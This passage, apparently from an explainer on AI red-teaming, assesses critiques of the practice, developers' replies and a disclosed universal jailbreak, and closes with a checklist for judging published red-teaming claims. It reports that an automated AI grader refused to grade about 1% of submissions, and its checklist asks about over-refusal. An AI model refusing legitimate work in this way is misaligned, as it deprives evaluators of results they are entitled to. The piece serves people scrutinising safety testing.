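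No exercise stopped a release, but that doesn't prove the tests were only for show, because developers can repair a model and then release it, as OpenAI did with DALL-E. Critics would need evidence that developers ignored serious findings or would have released the models whatever the testers found. The six exercises were also a small sample from the early years of the practice, and Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies had made public. Critics can still reasonably ask a developer which result would have delayed its product, and if it can't say, outsiders have little reason to believe that any would have.

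Of the 104 papers, 69 studied only harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 studied only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the first kind of harm has received too much attention, because people can disagree about where hate speech begins and still suffer from it. The disagreement is also a good reason to involve human testers, since software can check for a leaked phone number much more easily than it can judge hate speech.

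Feffer and colleagues want developers to keep red-teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also want clearer definitions, public reporting and other kinds of evaluation alongside it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly describes the practice as a small part of a more complete set of tools, and criticises it for concentrating on technical flaws in models.

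Developers have replied partly by describing their experience. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, acknowledges a "healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red-teaming works, and offers eight lessons and a set of case studies from more than 100 products. It argues that red-teaming should imitate real attacks on complete systems instead of only testing the model, which partly answers the complaint about narrowness. The team that did the work chose the case studies, so they can show that red-teaming finds real faults, but not how often the company ignored them.

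Publishing unflattering results is a stronger reply. Anthropic disclosed the universal jailbreak found in its public test and reported that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions. It estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also answers some of the criticism by naming several outside testers and giving the number of runs as well as percentages. But it has the gaps described earlier, such as not naming the jailbreak testers or any outside testers for self-harm, hate and violence. Readers can therefore assess the hacking results much better than the results on the everyday harms that more users are likely to meet.

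### A checklist for published claims

Feffer and colleagues offer questions for people planning a red-teaming exercise, and many are equally useful to someone reading about one afterwards. The table combines some of these with questions that follow from the problems above. Few published claims will do well on every row, and one missing answer isn't a reason to dismiss a result.

| Ask | Be cautious if |
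|---|---|
| Which version did people test? | The developer later changed the model or its filters, or the public uses a different version |
| What result would have delayed the release? | The developer set the standard after seeing the results, or never set one |
| What counted as a success? | Only a complete break counted, and there are no figures for partial ones |
| How many goals were there, and how many tries at each? | The report gives one percentage and no number of tries |
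| Where did the prompts come from? | They come from an old public set, or many are rewordings of one another |
| Who graded the replies? | An automated grader did, and nobody checked it on this particular system |
| Who did the testing, for how long and with what access? | The report gives a large total of hours, but not the testers' skills or how they divided the time |
| What did nobody test? | The report lists no gaps in languages, users or types of harm |
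| Did over-refusal change? | The report covers only harmful requests |
| What happened to the findings? | The developer says it "mitigated" them but describes no retest |
| Who could publish a bad result or stop the launch? | Only people who depend on the launch could do either |
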